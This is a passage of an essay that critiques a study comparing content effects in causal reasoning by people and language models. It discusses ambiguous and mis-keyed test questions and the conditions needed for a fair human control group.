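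Studdiford and Lupyan reply that people's errors are too consistent to be slips of performance. However, limits on performance can also produce consistent errors. Firestone points out that people struggle with sentences that have several clauses nested inside one another, because their memory is limited. They would have the same trouble with those sentences on another day.

Another possibility is what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference. Researchers found that networks trained on a form of addition had already developed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with it. If content-sensitive heads interfere with sound causal reasoning in the same way, switching them off should help where the content is misleading, as in the 96 questions that vary one noun. According to the paper's regression tables, Gemma-4-12b did better on these questions with its content-sensitive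 heads switched off than with random heads switched off. But it did better still with its structure-sensitive heads switched off, which interference does not explain.

### Questions with more than one sensible answer

Because the story mentions a stove, a reader may assume that Ali is about to heat the soup. This assumption explains the four soup results as well as an association between stoves and heat does. Adding that Ali leaves the soup on the table could separate the two explanations. People who had filled in the heating step should then change their answer to "colder", while people who were relying on the association should mostly keep answering "warmer". Studdiford and Lupyan admit that their questions are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the likelier option, but this doesn't help when the story itself suggests the other option.

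Some of the official answers are also doubtful. In one question, Ali bumps a wine glass and the wine spills on the floor, and the reader has to choose where the glass was. The official answer is the floor, but 73% of people chose the table, which seems at least as sensible. A larger Gemma model also strongly preferred the table. In another question, Mark starts north of Milwaukee and walks until he is northeast of it. He must have walked east, but the official answer is west, so the researchers counted the 73% of people who chose east as wrong.

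Questions like these can make people and models look more alike, because both lose marks for the same sensible answers. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the official answers 90% of the time. If it usually gave sensible answers to questions whose official answer is wrong, then at most about one in ten of all the questions can be wrong in this way, and such questions cannot explain most of people's errors. Ambiguous stories could explain more of them.

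### What a fair human control requires

Testing people and models under different conditions has misled researchers before. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for reporting the number of human participants, how they were recruited and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

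Identical conditions can still affect people and models differently. Models did worse on analogy problems when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders of the models replied that the new task required counting positions, which models of the time did badly without a tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. Researchers can sometimes make a comparison fairer by placing the model's restrictions on people. Image-recognition networks label certain meaningless patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle, partly because they have to choose from a fixed list. When researchers gave people a few labels from that list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

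A perturbation test also needs people to answer both the original and the altered questions. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 70% when the wording changes. If people's accuracy falls from 90% to 76% on the same questions, the change has hurt both about equally, and the model's drop is no evidence that it lacks an ability people have. The drop is much better evidence of such a lack if people stay at 90%.

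Ideally, people and models should both take the test twice, once answering quickly and once with time to reason. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, the slowest 15% of people were the only group that did better than chance on the realistic card puzzles. If content effects shrink when people have more time, limited performance explains those effects better than a missing causal model does. A few careful readers should also check the questions beforehand and explain their answers. This would probably have caught the mistake about Milwaukee.

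The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of comparing machines with an idealised picture of people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to excuse people's errors as slips while counting a model's errors against it. But people are not always as fragile as models. On the *METER* benchmark, people lost far less accuracy than GPT-5 when the questions moved from stated causes to counterfactuals.
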